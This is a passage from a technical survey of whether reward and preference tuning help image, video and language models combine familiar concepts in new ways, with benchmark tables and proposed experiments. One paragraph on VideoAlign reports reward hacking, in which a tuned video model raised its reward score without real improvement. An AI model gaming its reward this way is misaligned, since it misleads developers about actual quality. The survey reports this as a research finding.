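Tong and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of four pictures, without any tuning. Selection with UnifiedReward scored 84.5 on GenEval, while the best tuned model in the table scored 81.0 with a single picture. The comparison favors selection because it uses four pictures per prompt, but it shows that a reward model can be used to pick better pictures on GenEval even when tuning on its scores transfers poorly.

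### When safety tuning weakens composition

Tuning for an unrelated goal can make composition worse. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing sexual images. Many of them retrain the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, so that it treats unsafe prompts like safe ones. These methods aren't preference or reward tuning, but they also raise the question of how tuning affects prompts it wasn't aimed at.

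One method, DES, lowered scores on TIFA and GenEval but showed almost no side effects on the usual measures. FID, which compares a set of generated images with real ones and is better when lower, improved from 17.2 to 16.2, and CLIPScore fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. TIFA fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with a 13-point drop on questions about food, and the average over four GenEval tasks fell from 60.8 to 56.7.

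With another method, AdvUnlearn, the loss was more specific to combining objects. The model's GenEval score for one object barely changed, from 98.1 to 96.3, and its score for the color of a single object was also nearly the same. Its score for two objects fell from 34.9 to 20.5.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in the text encoder. After safety tuning, its representations of harmless prompts moved closer together, and the prompts' nearest neighbors changed. Under DES, TIFA scores fell most in the categories whose neighborhoods changed most, with a correlation of −0.90. This correlation covers only 11 categories and doesn't establish a cause.

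Their intervention is stronger evidence. They added two terms to DES, one to keep the representations spread out and another to preserve the similarities between related prompts. TIFA recovered to 75.4 and the GenEval average to 59.8. Attempts to get sexual images past the safeguards succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for DES and 67.6% for the base model, so most of the damage to composition was avoidable with little loss of safety.

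## Video models

Like an image generator, a video generator has to combine concepts, but it also has to avoid mixing them up while things move. This table gives a prompt for each added requirement.

| What the video must get right | Example prompt | How a grader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes stay with their objects | "a green bagel rolls past a metal flamingo" | Find both objects in frames from the whole clip and check color and material in each frame |
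| Each actor has its own motion | "a dog walks left while a robot jumps in place" | Track both actors and compare their paths |
| Events happen in order | "a dog turns left and then turns right" | Find when each turn starts and ends, then compare the times |

A single frame is rarely enough to judge the last two. A still of a cat beside a car fits both "a cat walking away from a car" and "a cat walking toward a car". Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues report in *Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026) that leading generators often get such prompts wrong, for example by reversing the cat's direction.

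*Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes a grader that covers all three requirements. A vision-language model first writes a scene graph listing the video's objects, their attributes, and their actions and relations with start and end times. The model then splits the prompt into single claims, such as "the cat is black", checks each against the graph and the video, and uses the results to give a score from 1 to 5.

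Kim and colleagues also tested graders on 600 cases, each with two videos and two prompts that differ only in timing. A grader passes a case if it scores the right video higher under both prompts. Random scoring would pass 25% of cases, while a grader that ranks the videos the same way under both prompts would pass none. Their own grader passed 31.4%. VideoReward, VisionReward and UnifiedReward-Flex, the reward models used in the tuning results below, passed 0.8%, 0.5% and 23.1%. Tuning with reward models this inaccurate can hardly teach a generator to put events in the right order.

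### VideoAlign

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), from the VideoAlign project, describes VideoReward, a model that scores videos separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (fit to the prompt). To train it, the team collected 16,000 prompts about animals, people, food, vehicles and other subjects, used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from them, and hired annotators to compare pairs of videos. The part of the network that produces the first two scores can't see the prompt, so only the text alignment score can reward correct composition.

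They then relabeled the comparisons with VideoReward and tuned an in-house generator on them with a version of DPO. For the test, they gave the tuned model and the base model the same prompts and counted how often VideoReward scored the tuned model's video higher. The table shows these win rates for text alignment, where 50% means no change.

| Tuning method | VBench | VideoGen-Eval | TA-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
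| Supervised tuning on preferred videos | 52.8 | 46.4 | 57.8 |
| DPO, weaker KL penalty at noisier steps | 51.0 | 28.1 | 38.0 |
| DPO, constant KL penalty | 75.4 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| DPO, constant KL penalty, text alignment as the only reward | 69.1 | 65.5 | 84.5 |

VBench is a widely used benchmark that scores video quality and fit to the prompt by category. TA-Hard is the most relevant set here. Liu and colleagues wrote it because the other two sets were fairly easy. In one prompt, a fox and a rabbit play a piano duet. In another, a basketball with a mohawk and a soccer ball with a bandana play hopscotch, and the two balls move differently. The best general-purpose version won 73% of comparisons on TA-Hard and 75% on VBench, so its advantage was nearly as large on strange combinations.

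This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test withheld combinations. Liu and colleagues don't report which pairs of concepts in TA-Hard also occur in the tuning prompts, and the two sets of prompts differ in more than how they combine concepts. The percentages are consistent with about 71 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The tuning labels and the verdicts both came from VideoReward. Human raters confirmed the improvement on VideoGen-Eval, but Liu and colleagues report no human ratings for TA-Hard.

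A win rate also measures only how often the tuned model did better, not how much better it did. VBench's own score for how well a video fits its prompt rose only from 78.5 to 80.3, which closes 8% of the gap to a perfect 100.

The version with the weaker KL penalty shows how a single benchmark can mislead. Its text alignment was unchanged on VBench but much worse on the other two sets, even though its videos won 88% of the visual-quality comparisons on VideoGen-Eval. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward without improving overall.

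They found the same conflict when they steered the untuned generator with reward gradients while it made each video. Steering for visual and motion quality alone gave win rates of 86% and 93% on those two scores, but only 27% on text alignment. A reward that averages all three can therefore rise while composition gets worse.

### VisionReward against VideoScore

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the same generator, CogVideoX-2B, with two different reward models and compared the results. The first, also called VisionReward, answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video and combines the answers using weights learned from human choices. The second, VideoScore, is an earlier model trained on human ratings of videos.

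The tuning prompts came from VidProM, a collection of real users' requests. For the VisionReward run, Xu and colleagues generated four videos for each of about 22,000 prompts. They kept about 9,400 pairs in which the preferred video scored at least as well as the other on every dimension, then tuned the model on those pairs with DPO. They tested on VBench and on their own benchmark, MonetBench.

| Test | Base | Tuned on VideoScore | Tuned on VisionReward |
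|---|---|---|---|
| VBench: multiple objects | 68.43 | 68.66 | 71.54 |
| VBench: human action | 98.20 | 97.60 | 98.40 |
| VBench: scene | 55.60 | 56.25 | 57.57 |
| VBench: appearance style | 24.20 | 23.96 | 24.02 |
| MonetBench: stability | 0.272 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| MonetBench: dynamics | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| MonetBench: physics | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| MonetBench: preservation | 0.584 | 0.557 | 0.661 |

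Tuning on VideoScore lowered six of the eight scores, though some of the changes are tiny. The likely reason is that VideoScore didn't generalize to the videos it had to judge. It agreed with people on 71.4% of pairs of two-second clips, but on only 54.9% of pairs of six-second clips from CogVideoX and similar generators. The generator was therefore tuned on labels that were little better than chance. VisionReward agreed with people on 72.1% of the pairs of longer clips.

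The comparison probably favors VisionReward, which appears to have also produced the MonetBench scores. Xu and colleagues describe the other run only as DPO with VideoScore, so the VisionReward run's stricter choice of pairs may explain part of the difference. On the more independent test of multiple objects, tuning with VisionReward raised the score by 3.1 points, removing about 10% of the remaining error, while tuning with VideoScore raised it by 0.2 points. The VBench prompts come from a different source than the tuning prompts, but they are not split into new and familiar combinations.

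The fall in the dynamics score matters for composition because a bagel that barely moves is easier to keep green. A model can therefore improve on the first requirement in the opening table by making videos with less motion, which may partly explain the gains in stability and preservation.

### UnifiedReward-Flex on Wan2.1

Wang and colleagues found a larger loss of movement when they tuned Wan2.1-14B, an open video generator, with GRPO and VideoReward. VBench's dynamic degree, a measure of how much movement the videos contain, fell from 58.6 to 41.6, even though VideoReward's instructions specify a low motion score when a video is largely static. With UnifiedReward-Flex as the reward, dynamic degree rose to 70.8.

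UnifiedReward-Flex also improved composition. The score for spatial relations rose from 72.6 to 80.8, removing 30% of the error, and the score for color rose from 87.7 to 89.6, removing 15%. The average across all VBench categories that measure fit to the prompt rose from 69.7 to 72.9, removing 11%. The videos also had more motion, so these gains can't be explained by more static scenes.

The tuning prompts came from DanceGRPO, an earlier project on tuning image and video generators, and the test prompts came from VBench. The two sets are worded differently, but Wang and colleagues don't say which combinations appear in both. VBench also tests color and spatial relations with separate prompts, so improvement on both doesn't show that the model can combine them, for example by putting a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. The videos had only 33 frames, about two seconds at Wan2.1's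 usual frame rate, which leaves little time for a sequence of events.

Later work hasn't filled these gaps. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants in a blind test preferred the tuned model's video 31.3% of the time and the base model's 19.2%, and rated the rest as ties. This is a real improvement, but it could come from any aspect of the videos. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a smaller Wan2.1 model on VidProM prompts and reports its final video results as scores from the same reward models it used for tuning.

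### T2V-CompBench and the limits of selection

None of these studies reports scores on T2V-CompBench, a compositional benchmark, before and after tuning. Kim and colleagues did use it to test selection, generating eight videos per prompt with the untuned Wan2.1-1.3B and keeping the one their grader scored highest.

| Category | Random video | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that stay the same | 77.5 | 81.7 |
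| Attributes that change | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Spatial relations | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| Motion | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Actions | 61.9 | 69.1 |
| Interactions | 59.5 | 63.6 |
| Counting | 45.7 | 58.8 |

Selection doesn't change the generator, but it gives a rough idea of what a reward could reinforce. Counting improved by 13 points, so the eight videos often included one with a better count, and the grader could often identify it. Motion improved by only 1 point. Either the eight videos rarely differed in how well they followed the requested motion, or the grader couldn't identify the best one. Either would be a problem for GRPO, which learns from differences within a group. Attributes that change over time are harder still, because the generator almost never gets them right.

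A generator with a low motion score may still be able to produce the right motion. In *TTOM* (2025), a language model plans where each object should be in every frame, and a brief optimization for each prompt then makes the generator's attention follow the plan. This raised the T2V-CompBench motion score of Wan2.1-14B from 0.27 to 0.49, and the score for changing attributes from 0.06 to 0.12. The generator could apparently produce much of the motion once it had a plan. Preference tuning might also bring out this ability, but only with a reward model that recognizes the right motion.

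### Simulated physics

Much cleaner train-test splits exist for video models trained from scratch. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on videos of simple shapes moving and colliding in a two-dimensional simulator. The simulator follows exact laws, such as inertia and the conservation of energy, so the researchers could generate as much data as they needed and control which conditions appeared in training.

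The tests covered familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar conditions, and conditions outside the training range. Suppose training included small fast balls and large slow ones. A large fast ball would be a new combination, while a ball faster than any in training would be out of range.

Kang and colleagues found that video models generalized perfectly under familiar conditions and failed outside the training range. Results on new combinations fell in between and improved with scale. This is consistent with results from the small image models in Section 4, which also did better on withheld pairs when training covered more combinations.

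Further experiments suggested that the models imitated the closest training example rather than learning general physical rules. Color mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. If such a model were trained only on red balls and blue squares, we would expect it to treat a blue ball like a blue square. So a model may succeed on a new combination only because a training example was similar enough to copy.

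This evidence comes from training models from scratch on videos with known physics. Preference tuning starts from a pretrained generator, so it could make correct recombination more reliable without teaching new physics. It could also fail if the reward model, too, judges by color and overall appearance.

Researchers have since applied reward tuning to physics. *PhysRVG* (2026) uses a rule-based reward for the motion of rigid objects, computed with an object-segmentation model. *Reasoning Physical Video Generation* (2025) comes closer to Kang and colleagues' question because it uses supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning to handle unseen conditions such as new velocities. But new velocities correspond to the out-of-range test, not to recombination. The method also changes how the model represents video, so isolating the effect of the reward would require comparing the model before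 and after reinforcement learning.

*PhyCo* could supply the data to repeat the design in full. It has over 100,000 realistic simulated videos that systematically vary friction, bounciness, deformation and force. A researcher could leave out videos that combine high friction with strong force, keep each in other combinations, and measure how much reward tuning helps on familiar, recombined and out-of-range conditions.

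### The smallest useful experiment

The preference-tuning studies above found modest gains in composition on prompts from new sources, but none withheld particular combinations of concepts from training. So we know very little about whether preference tuning helps video models combine familiar concepts in new ways.

A small experiment could test this with four actors (a dog, a cat, a robot and a child) and four motions (walking left, walking right, jumping in place and standing still). The tuning prompts would leave out one motion for each actor, so the dog would never walk left, the cat would never walk right, the robot would never jump and the child would never stand still.

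If each prompt has two actors with different motions, there are 72 possible prompts, and 42 of them contain no withheld pair. The researcher could tune on 36 of those 42 and keep six for testing, chosen so that swapping the two motions produces a prompt with two withheld pairs. For example, "a dog jumps in place while a robot walks left" uses familiar pairs, and "a dog walks left while a robot jumps in place" uses new ones. The two prompts contain the same words, so vocabulary and length can't explain a difference in the gain from tuning.

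The test needs 1,200 videos, with 50 per prompt from each of the base and tuned models. Each score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 3 points, but showing that the result isn't specific to six scenes would require more backgrounds. A tracker can grade these motions if the camera stays fixed, and people can check a sample. A second tuning run should withhold a different motion from each actor, as with the rotating diagonal in Section 2.

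Running the experiment once with human preferences and once with the tracker's score as the reward would also separate the effect of preference tuning from that of tuning on a rule. People should then do the final grading, since the tracker supplied one of the rewards. Replacing "while" with "and then" would make the same prompts test event order, but the results from Kim and colleagues suggest current reward models couldn't score it reliably.

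## Language models trained on single skills and tested on combined ones

Researchers have already tested language models in experiments similar to the one proposed at the end of Section 7. A program writes the tasks, so the experimenter knows which operations and which combinations of them earned a reward. The program also computes each task's one correct answer, which avoids nearly all the grading errors described in Section 3. However, the tasks are artificial, and the rewards are all rule-based.

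### Chains and branches

He and colleagues describe each task by its dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, such as inserting a number into a list. An arrow from one node to another means that the second step needs the output of the first. They distinguish three levels:

- Level I is a chain that repeats one skill, such as ten insertions in a row. The model has to stay correct for many steps.
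- Level II is a chain that mixes skills, such as insertions and deletions, so the model also has to switch between them.
- Level III has branches that merge, so a step may need results from several earlier parts of the work.

The chains use five data structures: arrays (ordered lists), binary search trees, heaps, hashmaps and Bloom filters. At Level III, the model builds a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list in half, summarizes each part, and merges the summaries. Each summary includes the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers.

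In [2, −1, 3, 1], for example, the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best run in the right half sums to 4. The best run overall is the whole list, which sums to 5. To find it, the model must add the best sum that ends at the middle (2 − 1 = 1) to the best sum that starts there (3 + 1 = 4). By then, its work on the left half may be far back in the text.

### Rewarding single operations or whole sequences

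He and colleagues tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They rewarded one, RL-Atomic, only for single operations and the other, RL-Compound, only for sequences. Both versions used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The tuning tasks had lengths from 5 to 10, and the test tasks went up to 30. Length means the number of items in the starting data structure and, for a sequence of operations, also the number of operations.

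Here is one of their array tasks, with positions counted from zero. The last column shows the result if the model's only mistake is counting from one in the first deletion.

| Operation | Correct list | List after one early mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48] | [94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48] |
| Delete position 4 | [94, 89, 79, 60, 48] | [94, 89, 79, 41, 48] |
| Delete position 4 | [94, 89, 79, 60] | [94, 89, 79, 41] |
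| Insert 33 at position 1 | [94, 33, 89, 79, 60] | [94, 33, 89, 79, 41] |
| Insert 26 at position 4 | [94, 33, 89, 79, 26, 60] | [94, 33, 89, 79, 26, 41] |
| Delete position 3 | [94, 33, 89, 26, 60] | [94, 33, 89, 26, 41] |
| Delete position 0 | [33, 89, 26, 60] | [33, 89, 26, 41] |

The model carried out five of the six operations correctly and gets no reward.

RL-Atomic often improved on single operations, but its gain on sequences was marginal at Level I and close to zero at Level II. At Level III, its accuracy soon fell to near zero as the lists got longer, even though every model, including the untuned one, was almost perfect on the single steps. He et al. plot the accuracies without listing them.

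RL-Compound did much better than RL-Atomic on sequences at all three levels and about as well on single operations. Its accuracy still fell as sequences got longer, most sharply at Level III. The Level II pattern also appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models from other developers.

These results show that training on operations one at a time isn't enough, but they don't show how well RL-Compound handles new combinations. It was trained on random mixtures of insertions and deletions, so up to length 10 its test resembles the random split in Section 2. Above length 10, mainly the length is new. A stricter test would withhold a pattern, such as a deletion directly after two insertions, from every tuning sequence.

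RL-Compound also practiced several times as many operations as the other version, because the two had the same number of updates but each sequence contains 5 to 10 operations. This could explain part of the gap at Levels I and II, but it is unlikely to explain the gap at Level III, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the single steps.

Training on sequences helped less when a test required a skill the tuning hadn't covered. For example, He and colleagues tuned a model to build binary search trees, then asked it to build KD-trees, which require the model to sort two-dimensional points by splitting them along one dimension at a time. The gain was small, while tuning directly on KD-trees gave a much larger one.

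### Why accurate steps can still make a wrong sequence

Errors multiply over a sequence, as Section 4 showed for atoms in a picture. He and colleagues also point out that a sequence can lead to situations that single-operation training rarely covers. In the array example, the third operation inserts 33 into a list of four items. Single-operation tuning used lists of at least five, so it never covered that case.

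Their theory calls an operation together with its input a context, $c$. Let $q(c)$ be the share of single-operation training that consists of context $c$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error rate over that training. In a sequence of $T$ steps, let $\mu_t(c)$ be the probability of meeting context $c$ at step $t$ if there have been no mistakes so far. Then

$$P(\text{wrong final answer}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

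In the proof, a wrong final answer requires a first mistake at some step. The probability that it happens at step $t$ is at most the model's error rate averaged over the contexts that occur at that step. Summing over the steps gives the expected total error over all the contexts in the sequence. $C_T$ bounds how far this total can exceed $\varepsilon$, because it measures how heavily a sequence can rely on contexts that are rare in training.

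$C_T$ is at least $T$, and equals $T$ only if training covers each context in proportion to how often sequences lead to it. Then an error rate of 1% guarantees that a ten-step sequence fails at most 10% of the time. If one context occurs five times as often in sequences as in training, that limit rises to 50%. If sequences lead to a context that never occurs in training, there is no guarantee.

An extreme example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a sequence inserts the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, and the model makes a mistake only when it adds 20. If training covers the 20 insertions equally, its error rate is 5%, but the sequence fails every time.

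Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because the first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a first-step mistake always ruins the final answer, a model that gets 90% of sequences right can make such a mistake in at most 10% of them. This limit holds for any sequence length, but only for the contexts that occur as first steps.

At Level III, the model has to decide which branch to work on first when two are ready. Single operations never involve this choice, so even perfect accuracy on them does not limit how often the model chooses wrongly.

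The theory allows RL-Atomic to fail but doesn't predict that it will. A model that had really learned insertion would have no trouble with a four-item list, even though its training lists were longer. An upper bound of 50% also allows a failure rate of 2%.

The pilot study on tool calling suggests a simpler cause. He and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model turns a request into the right function calls. They tuned one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed one call, and another on 300 that needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. Again, the version tuned on single calls did poorly on multiple calls, while the version tuned on multiple calls did well on both.

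But the weather in one city doesn't depend on the result for another, so one wrong call can't corrupt the next as it does in the array example. The version tuned on single calls may have learned to stop after one. Counting how many calls it returned for each request would test this.

### Models that skip part of the problem

Reward tuning on single functions left exactly this kind of failure in the experiments of Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters, then gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, one function sorts the letters, another adds a reversed copy, and a third removes repeated neighbors. Applied in that order, they turn "nar" into "anr", then "anrrna", then "anrna". This is a Level 3 problem in their terms because it nests three functions. (These levels count functions and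 aren't the three levels of He et al.)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately through supervised training on its own correct solutions. The prompts contained only the function's name, so the model had to recall what the function did. The researchers then split the functions into two groups, rewarded correct answers to problems from one group, and tested the model on the other. The test therefore used only functions that the model had already learned but that hadn't appeared in reward tuning.

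Rewarding single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on three or more functions. Rewarding pairs, or a mixture of pairs and single functions, raised accuracy on three nested functions from about 5% to 30% and on four from about 1% to 15%.

Compounding errors can't explain why the model tuned on single functions did so badly. A model that got each function right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would still get 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. Yuan and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to Level 3 problems by type of mistake.

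After tuning on single functions, more than half the answers ignored the nesting, for example by applying one function and stopping. More than 35% misunderstood its structure. After tuning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and 28.1% were correct. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. Tuning on pairs apparently taught the model to work through the whole expression, and this carried over to functions and depths that the rewards hadn't covered.

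Training on pairs of string functions also helped with arithmetic. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 − 14 + 18 = 99. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through supervised training solved 17% of problems with three numbers. It solved 20% after training with rewards for single string functions, and 35% when the rewards included pairs of functions, although no reward involved Countdown. A model with the string training but no Countdown training failed completely.

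Depth and recombination are hard to separate in these results. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often conflate composition with length generalization. They track success on Countdown by the shape of the solution. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) and ((a + b) × c) − d both use four numbers, but only the first requires merging two separate results.

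### Skills that don't form a chain

Mathematical skills can be harder to combine than string functions. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems that each used one of two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. Each tuning run used 1,000 problems.

Accuracy on the single skills improved, in some cases greatly. It rose by nearly 70 percentage points from a base of 13% on a geometry task about rotating polygons, and from 6% to 22% on a pattern-matching task. Accuracy on the combined problems improved little or not at all, typically by about 6 points at most.

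This agrees with the results for RL-Atomic and for single string functions, where the rewards also covered no combinations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the lack of rewarded combinations explains the weak transfer in *OMEGA*. This is probably part of the reason, but the combined problems also require a different kind of combination.

In one setting, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

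$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$

$$x^4-3x^2-4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, but the model can't find it by comparing real roots, because the first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2. The model has to extend the idea of a common divisor from integers to polynomials. In Section 1's terms, that is arguably a new atom and not just a new arrangement of old ones. Reward tuning gave no improvement on these problems, and training on chains of familiar operations might not help either.

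Sun and colleagues report exceptions for two pairs of skills, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points. These gains shrank when they replaced one of the skills with a similar one. Some transfer is therefore possible without practicing the combination, at least when the skills are closely related.

### Practicing some of the combinations

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for solving linked pairs of ordinary mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. The answer is 7. The linked version calls this sum $X$, states that $Y$ is 6 less than $X$, and replaces the number 1 in the second problem with $Y$. The model must solve the first problem to solve the second, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

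The researchers tuned four models on such pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. They compared these models with ones that were reward-tuned on the original, unlinked problems.

| Model | Tuned on original problems | Tuned on linked pairs | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3 | 69.4 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 73.7 | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 80.4 | 34% |
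| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5 | 78.4 | 48% |

The models tuned on the original problems still did far better on chains than RL-Atomic did on long Level III tasks. This is probably partly because an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several steps, so tuning on such problems gave the models some practice at composition. Xu and colleagues also compared a smaller model with a version of it that had further reward tuning on ordinary problems. The tuned version scored 2.3 points higher on original problems and 6.6 points higher on chains.

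The link between the paired problems matters. Qwen3-4B averaged 28.1% on six standard benchmarks after tuning on the original problems and 30.3% after tuning on 12,000 linked pairs. The average was 24.8% when the researchers used the same pairs without a link, and 28.0% when they linked the problems but supplied the first answer.

Rewarding the final answer to a linked problem also serves as a check on the first step. Only 0.43% of the analyzed responses reached the right final answer despite a wrong answer to the first problem.

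### How much the model could already do

SCAN, COGS and CFQ, the older tests from Section 2, withhold some combinations from training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used them to compare supervised training with reward tuning after a supervised warm-up. It also used GeoQuery, in which the model turns questions about geography into database queries. The accuracies below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with reward given only for exactly correct outputs.

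| Test | Supervised | Reward-tuned | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 8% |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 15% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 4% |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 5% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 10% |

Every score rose, as with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the gains are modest. Fu and Liu conclude that reward tuning helps most with longer outputs. The SCAN results support this when measured in percentage points or by the odds used in Section 4, but tuning removed a larger share of the remaining errors on COGS and CFQ, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking.

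The gains may be small because supervised training had already taught the model to combine words. On the SCAN test with longer outputs, reward tuning raised the supervised model's accuracy with one attempt from 11.0% to 18.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 23.8%. This fits the elicitation view from Section 1.

The string experiment gave the opposite result on difficult problems. With five nested functions, the model tuned on single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. The image models in Section 6, by contrast, lost their lead under best-of-N. On single functions and pairs, where the earlier model could already find the answer with enough attempts, the tuned model's lead shrank with more attempts.

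*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result for a small model whose pretraining data was fully known. After reward tuning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even when given many more attempts. Tuning can therefore do more than make a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reward tuning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped a lot if the earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, but not at all if the model had only learned the separate parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with the string results, in which the model learned to compose from rewards alone.

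One difference is that Yuan and colleagues began by rewarding pairs, some of which their model could already solve. Chains of three to five problems may have produced almost no correct answers to reinforce. Starting the reward tuning with two-part chains would show whether this is the reason.

A more detailed reward is another possible remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Fu and Liu tried giving partial credit for using the right actions and for following the right pattern. On SCAN's longer outputs, this raised Llama's score from 18.5% to 23.4% but lowered Qwen's from 22.7% to 21.8%. On the other tests, the two rewards gave similar results.

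Their partial credit also has the flaw that Section 3 illustrated with a green bagel and a metal flamingo. The correct output for "jump twice and turn left" is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The wrong answer LTURN LTURN JUMP can earn all the partial credit because it has the same actions and the same pattern, one action twice and then another. After tuning with this reward, Llama scored 98% for actions and 92% for patterns on the longer outputs, but only 23% of its answers were exactly right.

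### Learning from examples

Supervised training on combined tasks gives mixed results. He and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to their insertion and deletion sequences and trained a model to imitate them. The model did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer sequences, where performance dropped less with reward tuning. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the two methods used different numbers of updates and the written solutions all followed fixed templates.

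Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers to pairs of functions. This raised accuracy on three nested functions by less than 1 point, compared with about 25 points from reward tuning. One possible reason is that GRPO directly makes wrong answers less likely, including those that ignore part of the expression, while training only on correct answers does not.

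Training on examples of combined skills seems to work better for writing. Skill-Mix, a test by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024), asks a model for a short text that uses several named skills at once, such as a metaphor and a particular kind of argument. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills, and the models then got better at combining four or five.

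The task may partly explain the difference. A weak metaphor doesn't make the argument after it wrong, so in this respect Skill-Mix is more like drawing a picture than editing a list. Its results come from supervised training, so they don't show what training with a reward would add.

### From correct answers to human preferences

All the reward tuning in this section used checks for correct answers, so applying the results to human preferences needs justification. The negative result is easier to extend, because if perfectly accurate rewards for single skills don't teach a model to combine them, less accurate preference judgments about those skills probably won't either.

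The benefit of practicing combinations is harder to extend to preference fine-tuning because it depends on rewarding answers only when the whole task is right. In the linked mathematics problems, a wrong first step almost never led to a reward. A person comparing two answers may choose the clearer one even if it skips half the request, and a reward model trained on such choices would reinforce the same failure that rewarding string pairs removed. A program can check five nested functions as reliably as two, but a reward model may be less reliable with five.

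Unlike a simple right-or-wrong reward, preference comparisons can guide a model before it has produced any correct answers, because people can often tell which of two incorrect answers is closer to correct. Such comparisons might have helped with the long algebra chains, provided that the preferred answers were closer to a full solution.

The string task could test both possibilities. Researchers could replace the program's reward with a reward model trained on people's choices between answers to problems with one or two functions, then use it to tune the generator. If the tuned model failed on three nested functions, researchers could use the program's correct answers to check whether the reward model had scored those answers wrongly or the generator had failed to learn from accurate rewards.

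## Language assistants given unfamiliar mixtures of instructions

Someone might ask a chatbot for a tiramisu recipe in under 100 words, with the word "espresso" at least twice and the steps in a numbered list. The model has almost certainly followed each of these instructions before, but perhaps never all of them together. Requests like this come from ordinary use, unlike the list and string tasks in Section 8, and most models that answer them have been preference-tuned. But researchers usually know much less about what the tuning covered.

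### Stacking constraints on one answer

The best-known test of such requests is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The constraints come from 25 templates, such as a length limit, a required keyword or an output format. Short programs check whether the answer meets the constraints. By 2025 many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most models had overfitted to those 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as using two declarative sentences for every question. It adds these to requests from real users to make 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

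The low scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting, because keeping a 2:1 ratio of sentence types is harder than including a keyword. The constraints are also new atoms, in Section 1's terms, rather than new combinations of old ones. The tuning experiments are more informative. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to further tune a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through DPO. The reward came from programs that checked IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 others, known as IFTrain, none of which appear in IFBench.

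| Test | Constraints used in tuning? | Before | After | Share of remaining error removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Yes | 81.1 | 92.2 | 59% | 2.8 |
| IFBench | No | 25.5 | 44.6 | 26% | 2.4 |

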